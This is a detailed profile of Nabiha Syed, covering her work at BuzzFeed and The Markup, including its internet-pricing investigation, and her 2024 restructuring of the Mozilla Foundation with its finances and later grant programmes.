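# Nabiha Syed at the Mozilla Foundation: career, the 2024 reorganization and views on AI accountability

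## Who is Nabiha Syed, and what did Syed do at The Markup?

Nabiha Syed is an American media lawyer and executive who has led the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit that owns the company behind the Firefox browser, since July 1, 2024. Before that she ran The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates how companies and governments use technology. The Foundation funds work on technology in the public interest, and Mozilla has put AI at the centre of its public mission. Within four months of taking over, Syed had cut about 30% of the Foundation's staff, and she has since steered it towards funding and building alternatives to the products of large AI companies.

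The Mozilla Foundation, which runs grants, fellowships, education and events, is the top organization in the Mozilla group. It owns the Mozilla Corporation, which makes Firefox and has its own chief executive. The group also includes smaller companies, among them Mozilla.ai, which does commercial AI research and development, and Mozilla Ventures, which invests in start-ups. Syed is the Foundation's executive director and Mark Surman is its president, though Syed's letter on joining listed Surman as president of Mozilla as a whole. Syed's job does not include running Firefox and covers the Foundation's staff and programmes, which the Mozilla Foundation (2024) described as advocacy and philanthropy.

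With the job, Syed took on the cause of "trustworthy AI", Mozilla's term since 2019 for AI built with privacy, fairness, transparency and human agency in mind. She had previously worked in accountability journalism, which checks what powerful institutions do against evidence, often using data and tools the newsroom builds itself. In the same letter, Syed connected the two, describing her whole career as "grappling with how technology can uplift or stifle human agency".

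### From media law to The Markup

Syed graduated in 2010 from Yale Law School, where she had helped found a clinic that trains students in media law. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press describes it as the first such clinic in the country in its profile *Nabiha Syed*. She then spent a year as First Amendment Fellow at The New York Times and three years at a media law firm. In a résumé published by DirectWomen, *Nabiha Syed*, she lists her work at the firm for The Guardian on Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance.

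Syed worked at the news site BuzzFeed from 2015 to 2019. She was its first newsroom lawyer and oversaw litigation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Nabiha Syed*. The best-known case concerned the Steele dossier, a set of unverified memos about Donald Trump and Russia that BuzzFeed published in January 2017. A technology executive named in the memos sued for libel. A federal judge in Florida ruled for BuzzFeed in December 2018 because the law protects reports about official proceedings. Syed also worked with BuzzFeed's data science team to build an internal ethics assessment for machine learning products.

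The Markup was in trouble before Syed arrived. The Markup (2018) announced its start in September 2018 with $20 million from Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist, and $2 million from the Knight Foundation. Its founders were Sue Gardner, a former head of the Wikimedia Foundation, and two data-minded reporters, Julia Angwin and Jeff Larson. In April 2019, Gardner fired Angwin, the editor-in-chief. Axios reported in *Behind-the-scenes turmoil at Big Tech watchdog site The Markup* (2019) that the site had not yet published an article and that five of the seven newsroom staff quit in protest.

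The two sides gave different reasons for Angwin's firing. Angwin accused Gardner of wanting to turn the newsroom towards advocacy against technology companies, which Gardner denied (Skok, 2019, *Co-founder and editor of new tech watchdog site The Markup abruptly departs*). Gardner and Larson blamed Angwin's performance as a manager, including slow hiring. Newmark had given most of the $23 million raised for the launch, according to Nieman Lab, a Harvard site that covers the news business. He promised to look into the firing. By the end of May, Gardner and Larson had left.

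In August 2019 The Markup (2019) announced that Angwin had returned as editor and that Syed was president, both reporting directly to a new independent board. Syed writes in her résumé that the main investor promoted her from general counsel. The announcement describes her only as the new president, so she either held the general counsel job very briefly or never formally started it. The site launched in February 2020, and by April 2022 The Markup (2022) listed Syed as president and CEO.

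At The Markup, Syed mostly built and maintained the organization. In her résumé, she claims growth from zero to 30 employees, $32 million raised, a labour contract and the eventual sale. Starting the count at zero slightly overstates the growth, since Angwin's reporters returned when Syed arrived, and the $32 million may overlap with the $23 million that others raised before her. The editors and their staff did the journalism, though Syed had real influence over the coverage through her role in choosing an editor. Angwin ran the newsroom for its first two years, and Stephen Adler, formerly of Reuters, filled in during 2022. Sisi Wei then took over after a search led by Syed and the board (The Markup, 2022).

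### The comparison of internet offers

Syed still cites The Markup's investigation into the price of home internet. The story, which Fortune carried as *Internet providers are giving poorer, less white U.S. neighborhoods worse connectivity* (2022), opens in New Orleans. AT&T offered a mostly white, upper-income neighbourhood there speeds almost 400 times those it offered a resident in another part of the city, for the same $55 a month. Charging one base price across a city, whatever speed an address can get, is known as tier flattening. Markup reporters Leon Yin and Aaron Sankin set out to learn who got the slow connections.

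The Markup's *How We Uncovered Disparities in Internet Deals* (2022) describes the full method. The reporters first checked addresses by hand and found that AT&T, Verizon, CenturyLink and EarthLink sold slow and fast service at the same price, a practice called tier flattening. They excluded Comcast and Charter, which did not do this. They then gathered more than 12 million street addresses from public datasets, matched each to its census block group, an area of 600 to 3,000 people, and randomly sampled 10% of the addresses in every block group.

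Each provider has a web page where customers can enter an address and see the available plans. The reporters wrote programs that sent the sampled addresses to the systems behind those pages, a technique they took from a 2020 Princeton study, and recorded the speed and price of the cheapest plan. Between April and October 2022 they made 1,606,964 queries. About 456,000 were for addresses without service, which left 1,151,430 offers in 45 cities.

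In some cities a provider sold nearly everyone the same speed, which left nothing to compare, so the analysis of who got which deal used only 848,618 offers in 38 cities. Speaking to MIT Solve, which runs a podcast on social entrepreneurs, Syed described over a million offers in 45 cities. That is everything the reporters collected, but the disparities come from the smaller set.

The reporters counted any speed below 25 megabits per second, the federal threshold for broadband at the time, as slow. Within each city, they compared the share of slow offers in the poorest quarter of addresses with the share in the richest quarter, and the share in the least White quarter with the share in the most White. They also compared neighbourhoods that government-sponsored maps of the 1930s had marked "hazardous" for mortgages (the origin of the word "redlining") with those the maps had rated highly. They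 counted a difference of five percentage points or more as a disparity. In Kansas City, for example, AT&T offered slow service to more than 54% of addresses in lower-income areas and 11% in upper-income ones.

Providers had argued that they upgrade their networks for business reasons. To test this, the reporters used a statistical model called logistic regression to estimate an address's chance of being offered slow service, after adjusting for population density, the number of competitors and how many households already had broadband.

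| Comparison within a city | Cities tested | Cities with a disparity | Disparity remaining after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower- and upper-income areas | 38 | 35 | 26 |
| Least White and most White areas | 32 | 21 | 10 |
| Redlined and highly rated areas | 22 | 22 | 13 |

The Markup wrote in its introduction that the pattern survived adjustment in the vast majority of cities. That is roughly accurate for income, a stretch for redlining, and wrong for race, since the racial disparity remained in fewer than a third of the cities tested. The unadjusted finding that people in poorer areas were more often offered much slower speeds for the same price is better supported. It still calls for some caution because it relies on advertised speeds, and the reporters did not measure actual ones. They also left significance tests out of the main comparison because neighbouring addresses tend to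 get the same offer and so are not independent observations.

None of the companies disputed that they charged the same price for different speeds. AT&T called the analysis "fundamentally flawed" because it ignored discount plans and a $30 monthly federal subsidy for poor households. The reporters replied that only about a third of eligible households in 30 large cities had signed up for the subsidy. The programme has since run out of money. An industry association added that old networks can cost more to maintain than new ones. That may well be true, but it does not explain why some customers still have old networks and others don't.

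The Markup sent the companies a draft of the method before publication, had academics review it, and released the data and code. It also published a guide, *Investigate Which Neighborhoods in Your City Are Offered the Worst Internet Deals* (2022), so local reporters could repeat the work.

The investigation came closest to changing a law in Los Angeles. The Markup's *Los Angeles Becomes First U.S. City to Outlaw Digital Discrimination* (2024) reported the investigation's local finding that AT&T was 21 percentage points more likely to offer slow service in the city's poorest neighbourhoods than in its richest. On January 24, 2024, the City Council voted 13–0 for a measure on "digital discrimination". LAist's *Los Angeles Cracks Down On 'Digital Discrimination' By Internet Service Providers* called it an ordinance, but KFI AM 640's *LA City Council Moves to Improve Internet Access Equity* (2024)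 describes a motion to update city law. "Outlaw" in The Markup's headline seems too strong, because the council told its civil rights department to take complaints, look for trends and forward cases to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and none of the three reports mentions a penalty the city itself could impose.

Like The Markup, a coalition of some 70 groups called Digital Equity LA pressed for the motion. Its letter of support to a council committee cited work by The Markup, the California Community Foundation and the University of California, Santa Barbara.

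The measure has since lost much of its basis. The council had asked officials to consider the FCC's definition of digital discrimination, which included unintended unequal results. In May 2026 a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's rules, partly because they covered unintentional discrimination, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Eighth Circuit Vacates FCC's Digital Discrimination Rules* (2026). LA Civil Rights' *Department Overview* (2026) lists the city department's enforcement areas as private commerce, education, employment and housing. A complaint about internet service might fit under commerce, but the department does not list it separately.

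### Blacklight, mortgages and a city chatbot

The Markup also built tools for readers. Blacklight, released in September 2020, lets anyone enter a web address. It opens the site in an automated browser and lists the tracking technology that loads, such as advertising cookies or scripts that record keystrokes. The Markup (2024) reports that people had run over 13 million scans by April 2024. Syed's résumé gives the figure as 13 million users, a much larger claim, since one person can run many scans.

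In 2022 reporters investigated one tracker, Meta's Pixel, in more depth, partly through a joint study with Mozilla. They found that it sent Facebook patient information from about a third of the country's top 100 hospitals and financial information from the tax-filing services H&R Block, TaxAct and TaxSlayer.

Two other investigations dealt directly with automated decisions and AI. In August 2021 Emmanuel Martinez and Lauren Kirchner published an analysis of more than two million applications for conventional home loans from 2019. Holding 17 factors constant, including income and debt, they found that lenders were 80% more likely to reject Black applicants than similar White ones. Lenders' associations fairly objected that the data lacked credit scores, although the public federal data don't include them. The analysis also cannot separate the effect of approval software from the effect of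 the loan officers who use it. In October 2022 the federal housing finance regulator approved newer credit-scoring models to replace an old one that the reporters had criticized, but under a process that Congress had set up in 2018.

New York City put an AI chatbot for business owners online in October 2023. In March 2024, Colin Lecher of The Markup reported that it was giving illegal advice, including that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. When ten members of The Markup's staff asked it whether landlords had to accept housing vouchers, it told all ten no, although the law requires landlords to accept them. The city added warnings but left the chatbot online. In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced plans to shut it down to save money.

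### Claims about impact

According to Syed's biography at The Markup, Congress has referred to the outlet's work 21 times, and that work has inspired "dozens" of class action lawsuits. Columbia Journalism School's *Nabiha Binte Syed* has both claims in the same words, so it is not independent support for them.

Other evidence confirms the kind of influence, but not the amount. After the tax-filing story, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden and Representatives Katie Porter and Brad Sherman wrote to the companies involved, and H&R Block customers filed a class action against Meta. No list accompanies the figure of 21. The Markup's announcement of its sale mentioned a new proposed class action over shared data "nearly every month" since June 2022. That is about twenty by April 2024, somewhat short of dozens, and it is unclear how many of the plaintiffs' lawyers were acting on The Markup's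 reporting. The awards are less in doubt. The Reuters Institute's *Nabiha Syed*, a more recent biography, keeps the Murrow and Loeb awards but omits both the figure of 21 and the dozens of lawsuits.

### The sale to CalMatters

In April 2024 CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that covers California, acquired The Markup. CalMatters chief executive Neil Chase told Axios that no money changed hands (*California news nonprofit CalMatters acquires tech news nonprofit The Markup*, 2024). CalMatters brought 72 employees and about $12.5 million in philanthropic funding, and The Markup brought 28 employees and $5 million. Nobody lost a job in the deal.

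Nieman Lab's *Seeking "innovative," "stable," and "interested"* (2024) reports that Syed had been thinking about a merger for some time, but that Chase credited David Boardman, The Markup's board chair, with first proposing the match. Chase insisted that neither newsroom needed rescuing. The merger was attractive partly because the two had few donors in common and partly because The Markup's stories had done well when they were local. The Markup had promised never to expose readers to third-party tracking. Chase admired that policy but would not yet commit to keeping it when the deal became public.

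Wei became chief impact officer of the combined organization, and Syed stayed on as an adviser until starting at Mozilla in July. By December, according to The Markup's *Our Real-World Impact In 2024* (2024), the joint newsroom had three times as many reporters as The Markup had on its own.

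## What did the 2024 reorganization of the Mozilla Foundation cut, and why?

The Mozilla Foundation announced Syed's appointment on May 15, 2024, putting her in charge of more than 100 full-time employees and a budget of $30 million a year. Mark Surman, who had run the foundation until then, wrote in a Mozilla Foundation post that she would also be responsible for charitable fundraising. He said her first three tasks would be to work with other public interest organizations to change the public story about AI, to create and fund open datasets, tools and research, and to build a worldwide community of people who could make responsible technology.

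These tasks closely follow the priorities that managers presented to the board in February 2024, in slides for the Mozilla Foundation's *Program Board Meeting* (2024). Syed therefore inherited the plan, and four months into the job she closed two of the three divisions that were supposed to carry it out.

### The Foundation's earlier programmes

From 2016 the Mozilla Foundation worked for what it called a healthy internet. A 2018 review concluded that it needed a more specific goal, and in 2019 it chose trustworthy AI. It planned to reach that goal through changes in how people in the industry work, new products, higher consumer demand and regulation. The plan's two end goals were agency and accountability, and accountability meant that companies would have to answer for AI systems that discriminate, abuse data or make people unsafe. In 2021 the Foundation narrowed its work to transparency,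 bias and data governance, while also building a wider movement.

The global programs division handled the philanthropy. According to the board slides, in 2023 it awarded more than $6.4 million to over 130 projects, supported 17 fellows and drew more than 7,200 people to Mozilla Festival (MozFest) events. Its Responsible Computing Challenge gave $2.7 million to 33 universities in Kenya, India and the United States to add computing ethics to their courses. The Foundation also backed the researchers Abeba Birhane and Deb Raji, who were developing open tools for auditing AI systems, though that project was running late.

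The advocacy division pressured companies and lawmakers. It spent nearly 90% of its budget on its own staff, so closing it cut jobs more than grants or advertising. In France it collected 90,040 signatures against a plan to make browsers block websites. The Foundation's consumer guide, Privacy Not Included, found that carmakers were collecting large amounts of personal data, and Senator Ed Markey cited the research in a letter to 14 of them. The Foundation also advised European regulators on giving researchers access to data from online platforms, and the European Commission's report on the subject cited the Foundation nine times. These examples come from the Foundation itself, and they show that officials paid attention to its work but not that the work changed a law or product.

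Advocacy accounted for less than a quarter of the Foundation's programme spending in 2023. *Financing an Open Internet*, by Muhlheim, the Mozilla group's finance chief, and Plohman, the Foundation's chief operating officer, puts the total at $26 million. Grants, fellowships and similar support received $17.2 million, campaigns and MozFest together received $6.2 million, and research received $2.6 million.

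### The cut

In August 2024, the Mozilla Foundation's *2023 and Beyond* (2024) still described the Foundation's grantmaking as having grown and become stronger. On October 30, Syed told the staff by email that the advocacy and global programs divisions were closing. TechCrunch broke the news, and by November 5 other outlets had also reported it, including Engadget in *Mozilla Foundation cuts 30 percent of its staff* (2024).

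Brandon Borrman, Mozilla's vice president of communications, confirmed a cut of about 30% but would not say how many jobs that was (Darmody, 2024, *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30pc of staff in division restructure*). The usual figure of 36 jobs is an estimate that SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla’s open internet advocacy efforts falter* (2024) derived from The Register's headcount of about 120. If the headcount was nearer the "more than 100" of the May announcement, the cut was closer to 30 jobs. A copy of the Foundation's tax filing for 2023 on Intellispect, a site that compiles data on nonprofits, lists only 66 employees. But it also shows a payment of $1.7 million to a contractor for "contract employees", so the 66 probably leaves out many of the staff who worked abroad.

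Several reports mentioned a separate, earlier round of layoffs in February 2024, before Syed joined Mozilla. The Mozilla Corporation cut about 60 jobs, or around 5% of its workforce according to TechRadar's *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30% of staff, ends advocacy work*. It was leaving businesses such as its social network and its virtual reality platform.

### Whether advocacy ended

Syed's email described the two divisions as "no longer part of our structure", and reporters at first took this to mean that the Foundation had given up advocacy. Borrman then sent reporters a second statement, saying that advocacy was still "a central tenet" of the Foundation's work and that the Foundation was rethinking its approach. Quinn, in *Mozilla Foundation Axes Staff, Halting Advocacy Efforts*, wrote that this walked back the original message and that Borrman offered no specifics.

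Both statements can be true, since an organization can close a department and still intend to do some of its work. But in the first statement, Borrman also spoke of ending some of that work and eliminating the jobs attached to it.

Much of the work of global programs continued under other managers. The Mozilla Foundation's list of teams, updated in 2025, puts grantmaking and education directly under Syed, and MozFest in a new community team. The Responsible Computing Challenge is probably part of education. The fundraising team took over the advocacy division's work of mobilizing supporters. The two kinds of work were already connected, because the advocacy division also ran the appeals for small donations and saw campaigning as a way to bring them in.

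The list has no team for policy campaigns or for pressure on companies, and none for the research group that global programs used to run. The two division heads, J. Bob Alotta and Ashley Boyd, are not among the team leaders. It is less clear what happened to Privacy Not Included. Mozilla still linked to the reviews, and to the Foundation's podcast IRL, from a homepage that also promoted its 2024 annual report, but this shows only that the old material stayed online. Some policy work continued at the Mozilla Corporation, which had its own policy staff, since the cut appears to have affected only the Foundation.

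The headlines exaggerated in treating everything as lost, since grants, education and the festival could continue elsewhere. They were more accurate about campaigning, because the staff who researched a company's conduct and then organized the public against it had no obvious successor.

### Syed's reasons

In the parts of the email that reporters published, Syed did not criticize either division or mention money. She wrote that technology and the wider world were changing relentlessly and that the Foundation needed to focus, which sometimes meant giving up excellent work that would not take it any further. "Lofty goals demand hard choices," she added. These reasons could apply to the closure of almost any division.

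Syed explained the changes more fully in 2025 on the podcast Computer Says Maybe. The host, Alix Dunn, described them as "creative destruction", and Syed adopted the phrase. She argued that the civil society groups the Foundation had supported for a decade had succeeded. Few people accepted ten years earlier that technology is political, she said, but the point had become unavoidable. In her view, the Foundation could therefore look beyond those groups to artists, designers, developers, parents and teachers who did not like where technology was heading.

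She also wanted these people to do more than raise awareness. She thought the Foundation should build technology that demonstrates an alternative and then argue from that experience. Her example was a builder whose new product does not work with other companies' products, and who can then argue for interoperability as someone held back by the lack of it. She argued that large companies benefit from a story in which they are the innovators and everyone else is a naysayer, and that working alternatives make that story harder to tell. She called the older approach of reducing harm necessary but insufficient, and said the Foundation still funded fellows who did that work.

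The argument for building technology fits the Foundation's record quite well. According to the board slides, the Foundation gave a little over $1.3 million to technology projects in 2023, about 4% of its spending that year. But managers already planned to double technical funding in 2024, so the change was a matter of degree.

Her point about a wider public is less convincing as a reason to close the advocacy division, which dealt with ordinary internet users more than any other part of the Foundation did. About 84,000 of the people who signed the French petition had not taken part in a Mozilla action for at least three years. Syed could reply that signing a petition involves people less than making something does. But one of the Foundation's two goals was to make companies answer for what they do, and general agreement that technology is political does not achieve that. She also gave the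 interview well after the decision, and people tend to give tidier reasons in hindsight.

### Critics and the accounts

The critics on record were mostly journalists, an analyst and open-source users, and they often did not distinguish between the Foundation and the Corporation. It's FOSS's *Mozilla Boots Staff Yet Again, Advocacy Unit Shut Down* (2024) described the cut as the end of a bad year that included the February layoffs and a disputed advertising feature in Firefox. Quinn objected that executives were sacrificing what some considered essential activism for business goals, although the Foundation and its subsidiaries had reported more than $1.2 billion in assets for 2022. The Foundation could not spend most of that sum on programmes. Its own net assets were $89.4 million at the end of 2022.

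Rob Enderle, an analyst whom SiliconANGLE interviewed, blamed Mozilla's dependence on Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. This is mainly a problem for the Corporation, but it also affects the Foundation. In 2023 the Foundation received $18.6 million in royalties from the Corporation and other Mozilla companies, about two-thirds of the income in its programme budget. In late 2024 a judge had not yet decided on remedies in a monopoly case against Google, and Google's payments to Mozilla were at risk. Syed could reasonably have worried about this, but neither she nor Borrman gave it as a reason in the statements that reporters published.

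The Foundation's own books are better evidence of financial pressure. Its managers had saved about $30 million between 2017 and 2021. They then agreed to spend $9.4 million of reserves on growth, including fundraising, and to break even by 2025. By February 2024 they had lowered their three-year fundraising projection from $44.1 million to $30.4 million and moved the break-even date to 2026. They also told the board that spending had to slow in line with the lower projection.

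The tax filings in ProPublica's *Mozilla Foundation* show how this developed. Their totals are higher than those in the slides because they cover more than the programme budget. The last column subtracts investment income from the year's result.

| Year | Contributions | Investment income | Total revenue | Expenses | Result | Result without investment income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $9.9m | $0.5m | $30.7m | $23.3m | +$7.3m | +$6.8m |
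| 2022 | $9.1m | $20.9m | $49.7m | $30.3m | +$19.5m | −$1.4m |
| 2023 | $7.8m | $37.6m | $64.7m | $39.8m | +$24.8m | −$12.8m |
| 2024 | $6.5m | $6.8m | $37.2m | $41.2m | −$4.0m | −$10.9m |

The Foundation's 2024 deficit was its first since 2017, and it would have come sooner without large investment income in the previous two years. Contributions had been falling since 2018, when they were $14 million, while expenses more than doubled between 2020 and 2024. Managers had budgeted for about $10.3 million in fundraising in 2024, but contributions fell almost $4 million short. The cut may have caused part of the shortfall, because it came just before the end of the year, when many people give, and disrupted the teams that raised money.

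The Foundation was still not in a financial emergency. It ended 2024 with net assets of $117.5 million, which was nearly three years of spending and almost the same as a year earlier. Muhlheim and Plohman called its financial outlook under Syed "strong". One critic, who posts on social media as BohwaZ, estimated that the layoffs would save around $5 million a year and argued that the Foundation's $117 million could have paid the same workers for 23 years. The savings estimate is plausible, because 30% of the pay in the 2024 filing comes to about $4.4 million before benefits. The 23-year figure would hold only if the Foundation could sell everything it owns and had no other deficit to cover. According to the slides, only about $60 million of the net assets was available for programmes.

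A saving of $5 million would have covered the 2024 deficit, but less than half of the gap that investment income had been hiding. The Foundation therefore had a good financial reason to cut something, though its reserves would have let Syed do it more slowly. That reason doesn't explain why she chose these two divisions, whose fundraisers brought in nearly all of the $7.8 million the Foundation received in contributions in 2023. Those in global programs raised $4.3 million from institutions, and those in advocacy raised $3.45 million in small donations. On budget grounds alone, there was reason to protect both divisions, so the choice of what to close looks mainly strategic. There is no public record of how the board weighed that choice, because the presentations listed on the Mozilla Foundation's *Board* page stop in February 2024.

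## What has the Foundation done since the reorganization?

Since late 2024, the Mozilla Foundation has focused on small grants to people who build technology, a data marketplace and a revived festival. Two of its 2026 grant programmes, an incubator cohort and the fellowships, total about $2 million. Most of the new work started in late 2025 or later, so as of December 2026 there is far more information about money and applicants than about results.

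### Three priorities and new teams

Syed named three priorities in *Imagining, co-creating and translating our way to a better tech future*, an essay for Mozilla's 2024 annual report. The first was imagination, which meant picturing a better internet before trying to build it, one where people make things as well as look at screens. The second was co-creation, which meant people in different countries and professions shaping technology together, and Syed promised that the Foundation would share its own process of change online. The third was translation, which meant bringing together technical and non-technical people, such as engineers and social scientists.

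The programmes fit these headings loosely. Imagination covers Creative Futures, a residency in which technologists and communities design and test alternative technical infrastructure, and probably also the Foundation's new magazine, Nothing Personal. Co-creation covers Common Voice, for which volunteers record speech. Translation happens mostly through the festival and the fellowships. The headings are broad enough to cover much of what the Foundation did before, and two of Syed's own examples, Common Voice and the Responsible Computing Challenge, predate her tenure. A newer idea in the essay is to ask whether a use of AI is "worthy" of the water, energy, time and brainpower it takes.

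Syed also described five areas of work, including "Products and Programs" and "Community and Campaigns". The Mozilla Foundation's 2025 team list has no products team, and the community team's name no longer includes "campaigns". A new team called Imagination & Strategic Growth, led by Ziyaad Bhorat, runs Creative Futures and a second programme, Counterstructures.

Besides the fundraising team, two parts of the Foundation now work on advocacy. On its strategy wiki, Mozilla divides the Foundation into a core team, which Syed runs, and Mozilla.org. The core team is responsible for "philanthropic programs and advocacy", while Mozilla.org directs the whole group and coordinates its public policy work.

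### The Foundation's part in Mozilla's strategy

The Foundation promised on its wiki to release its own strategy in early 2026. Mozilla's (2025) plan for the whole group for 2026–2028 is more detailed and has three pillars: open source AI for developers, consumer products, and public interest AI. Mozilla's companies are responsible for most of the first two, while the third depends on the Foundation.

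Public interest AI here means technology that markets neglect. Mozilla wants to build it with communities, governments and philanthropists outside the big tech hubs. It argues for this by pointing to growing demand for "sovereign" AI, which a country or community can own and control. American and Chinese companies dominate the market, and Mozilla thinks governments and public interest groups can meet this demand only by pooling their resources.

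The plan gives the Foundation three jobs. The first is to look after shared infrastructure such as datasets, mainly through the Mozilla Data Collective. The second is to connect the educators, lawyers, designers and activists who make public interest technology, by rebooting the festival, creating an education network and giving more technical grants. The third is to persuade governments that open source software can give them the independence they want.

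Mozilla wrote openly about the obstacles, saying that people see the Foundation "as advocacy, not tech-focused", and that much of its earlier work had dealt with the risks of technology when it should now shift towards building. This explains the turn away from campaigning more clearly than Syed's email to staff eight months earlier. Mozilla also noted that the charitable programmes are core to its tax-exempt status and must keep pace with its investment returns, so the group has a legal reason to keep funding them.

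The targets for 2028 would reveal little about whether the third pillar is working. Mozilla wants every operating organization in the group to have at least one flagship AI product that advances its values, up from 40%. It also wants its community of developers, fellows and supporters to grow by 10% a year, but had no baseline for that when it published the plan. Neither target measures whether governments adopt open systems because of the Foundation's work.

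### Common Voice and the Mozilla Data Collective

Common Voice collects recordings that developers can use to train speech software. It has datasets in more than 300 languages, and the Mozilla Foundation counts over a million donated voices on its homepage. These figures are good evidence of participation, but they cannot show whether the project has led to speech products that work in languages where they previously failed.

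The Mozilla Data Collective is a marketplace where people share datasets on terms they set. It grew partly out of Common Voice and was built in the Foundation, then spun out as a company. Mozilla's wiki describes it as the first social enterprise that the Foundation incubated. In December 2025 posts carried by Lightnews (2025), Mozilla said the collective gives communities control over how their data fuels AI. By June 2026, the technology press had profiled it in Gillin's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust* (2026).

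The marketplace addresses a weakness of open data, which is that people who give recordings to a fully open dataset have little say over who uses them afterwards. A community that offers its data through the marketplace can attach conditions first. But the conditions matter only if developers accept them, and many developers can get data elsewhere without asking. It is also hard to check what a company does with a dataset once it has a copy. The best evidence of success would therefore be repeat buyers, income for contributors and cases where someone enforced the terms.

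Mozilla has still made the Data Collective a priority. Growing it is the only project that *What we're building*, part of Mozilla's 2025 annual report, names for the Foundation's programmes team in 2026. A separate group under Mozilla's new chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, also plans to invest in it.

### Grants for people who build

The Foundation launched its incubator on November 6, 2025. In the announcement, *Good tech needs more runway* (2025), the Mozilla Foundation says many promising tools die in the gap between a working prototype and a project that can sustain itself. Teams get a grant, coaching and introductions to users and funders, and in return must work in the open and share what they learn. Syed calls the aim product-community fit, meaning that a product serves the community it was made for, at whatever size. According to the Foundation, the strongest teams can move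 on to a second track with more money and individual support.

The first cohort had four teams:

- MethaneMapper, from the United States, uses satellite data and AI to find gas leaks.
- Code Carbon, from France, measures the carbon footprint of software.
- Fundación Vía Libre, from Argentina, has a tool that lets people without technical training expose bias in language models.
- Proyecto Respira, from Paraguay, forecasts air quality in Asunción.

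Three of the four projects deal with pollution or emissions, and only the Argentine project tests the products of large AI companies. As evidence that openness works, the Foundation cited developers in multiple countries who were already reusing Code Carbon's toolkit. The incubator cannot have caused that reuse, because the Foundation cited it on the day the incubator opened. Mozilla's earlier support may have contributed, since Syed's 2024 essay had already listed Code Carbon among the projects the Foundation backed.

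The second cohort, Democracy x AI, is larger and more competitive. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026), a notice for the university's researchers, asks for a working technology, a team that can commit for 12 months and at least some open source code, or a clear plan for it. Proposals were due in March 2026 and the cohort was to begin in June. Mozilla Foundation's *Democracy x AI Cohort* reports 1,073 applications from 114 countries for ten places. The largest share, 44%, concerned trust in institutions and their accountability, and tools for auditing AI systems were among the most competitive areas.

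Those numbers show strong demand for funding, including for the kind of accountability work that the closed divisions used to support, but they don't yet show any effect on democracy. The ten teams are only about halfway through their year, and the early lessons the Foundation has published are mostly principles, such as that AI should not replace human decisions.

The fellowships are much older and have more than 200 alumni. Mozilla Foundation's *2026 Mozilla Fellows Request for Nominations* describes two kinds of fellowship. Rising technologists spend the year with a civil society organization and work on a problem the organization has chosen, while established ones run their own projects. Fellows keep the rights to their work but agree to release code and non-confidential material under open licences.

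| Award for 2026 | Recipients | Amount each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy x AI, first stage | 10 teams | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Democracy x AI, second stage | 2 of the 10 | $250,000 more | $500,000 |
| Fellowships | Up to 10 people | $100,000 with a host, $125,000 independent | Up to $1.25 million |

The Foundation's grants to projects in 2023 averaged about $49,000, so the incubator's first-stage grant is about the size of an ordinary grant before the reorganization. The main additions are the coaching and the chance of a much larger second award. The number of fellows has fallen from 17 in 2023 to at most ten. The Foundation makes other grants too, so this does not show that its total giving has shrunk.

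The Foundation's accountability work has survived best in its fellowships. Auditing AI systems is one of the six focus areas, and several of the host organizations investigate powerful institutions. Bellingcat, a collective of investigative journalists, wanted a fellow to look for security risks in the tools such journalists use. Instituto Fogo Cruzado, a Brazilian nonprofit, wanted to extend its monitoring of police violence from four state capitals to 27. Achieving that would be an unusually clear result. The Foundation forecasts that fellows' work will reach thousands of people each year, but this is a weaker test, because reaching people is easier than changing what an institution does.

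The Foundation also gives jointly with others. Longterm Wiki's profile of the Foundation lists it as a founding member of Humanity AI. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) describes the group as an initiative led by ten philanthropies. In September 2026 Humanity AI (2026) offered $10 million to American nonprofits for community-led projects on education, work and the arts. Applicants whose projects rely on AI models get priority if they use open ones, which suits Mozilla's strategy. The $10 million is from the whole coalition, not Mozilla alone.

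### A new brand and two festivals

The Foundation rebranded in 2025. According to Briefly's *Nabiha Syed remakes Mozilla Foundation in AI, Trump era*, a summary of a news article, Syed said that the "onslaught of AI slop" and the spread of surveillance had led the Foundation to return to first principles, starting with why anyone cares about an open internet. The Foundation now promises on its homepage to "make good tech the norm". This phrase is friendlier than the older "trustworthy AI", but it is harder to hold anyone to because the older term came with a list of qualities to check.

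Syed attended the Mozilla Festival for the first time in November 2025, in Barcelona. She opened it in conversation with Ruha Benjamin, a Princeton professor who writes about race and technology. In Mozilla Festival's *On Unlearning with Ruha Benjamin* (2025), they discussed "unlearning", or breaking free of inherited stories, including the biases in digital systems and the myths behind laws, in order to think and build differently.

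The fullest outside account comes from Alix Dunn's podcast, Computer Says Maybe (2025). Dunn, who moderated three of the panels, found the festival more global, political and creative than earlier ones, which had felt drier and more technical. Helen Turvey, a Mozilla board member who has missed only the first festival, recalled that people had sometimes felt unwelcome at earlier festivals because of their politics, colour or gender.

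Much of the programme was critical of large technology companies. On a panel about data centres, the researcher Paz Peña said Uruguay's government had refused to reveal how much water a Google data centre would use, calling it a corporate secret, until a court rejected that claim. Abeba Birhane, now an adviser to the incubator, gave the full version of a talk that had faced attempted censorship at the AI for Good conference.

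At a meeting for funders before the festival, people said it would help to know how much risk each funder was willing to take, and Syed set up a breakout session on the spot. She told the podcast that political risk had become a concern for funders in the United States, but that nobody knew which funders would take on which fights.

Syed also said she judges a festival by looking for three to five pairs of people exchanging contact details in the five minutes after a talk. Over time, she would like to track who in the community asks whom for advice and who invests or writes together. Such tracking would provide better evidence than attendance, but it would still measure relationships rather than their results.

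Someone at a question session asked how Mozilla keeps industry from setting its agenda. Dunn shared the concern, because AI companies benefit when everyone feels obliged to talk about AI. The question is fair because Mozilla wants a flagship AI product from each of its operating organizations.

The festival returned to Barcelona on October 28–30, 2026, with the theme "Wilding", a reference to the practice of letting damaged land regenerate. *Mozilla Festival 2026*, the programme published by the Association for Progressive Communications, lists a track on the limits of traditional advocacy in holding technology accountable, which is similar to Syed's argument for the reorganization.

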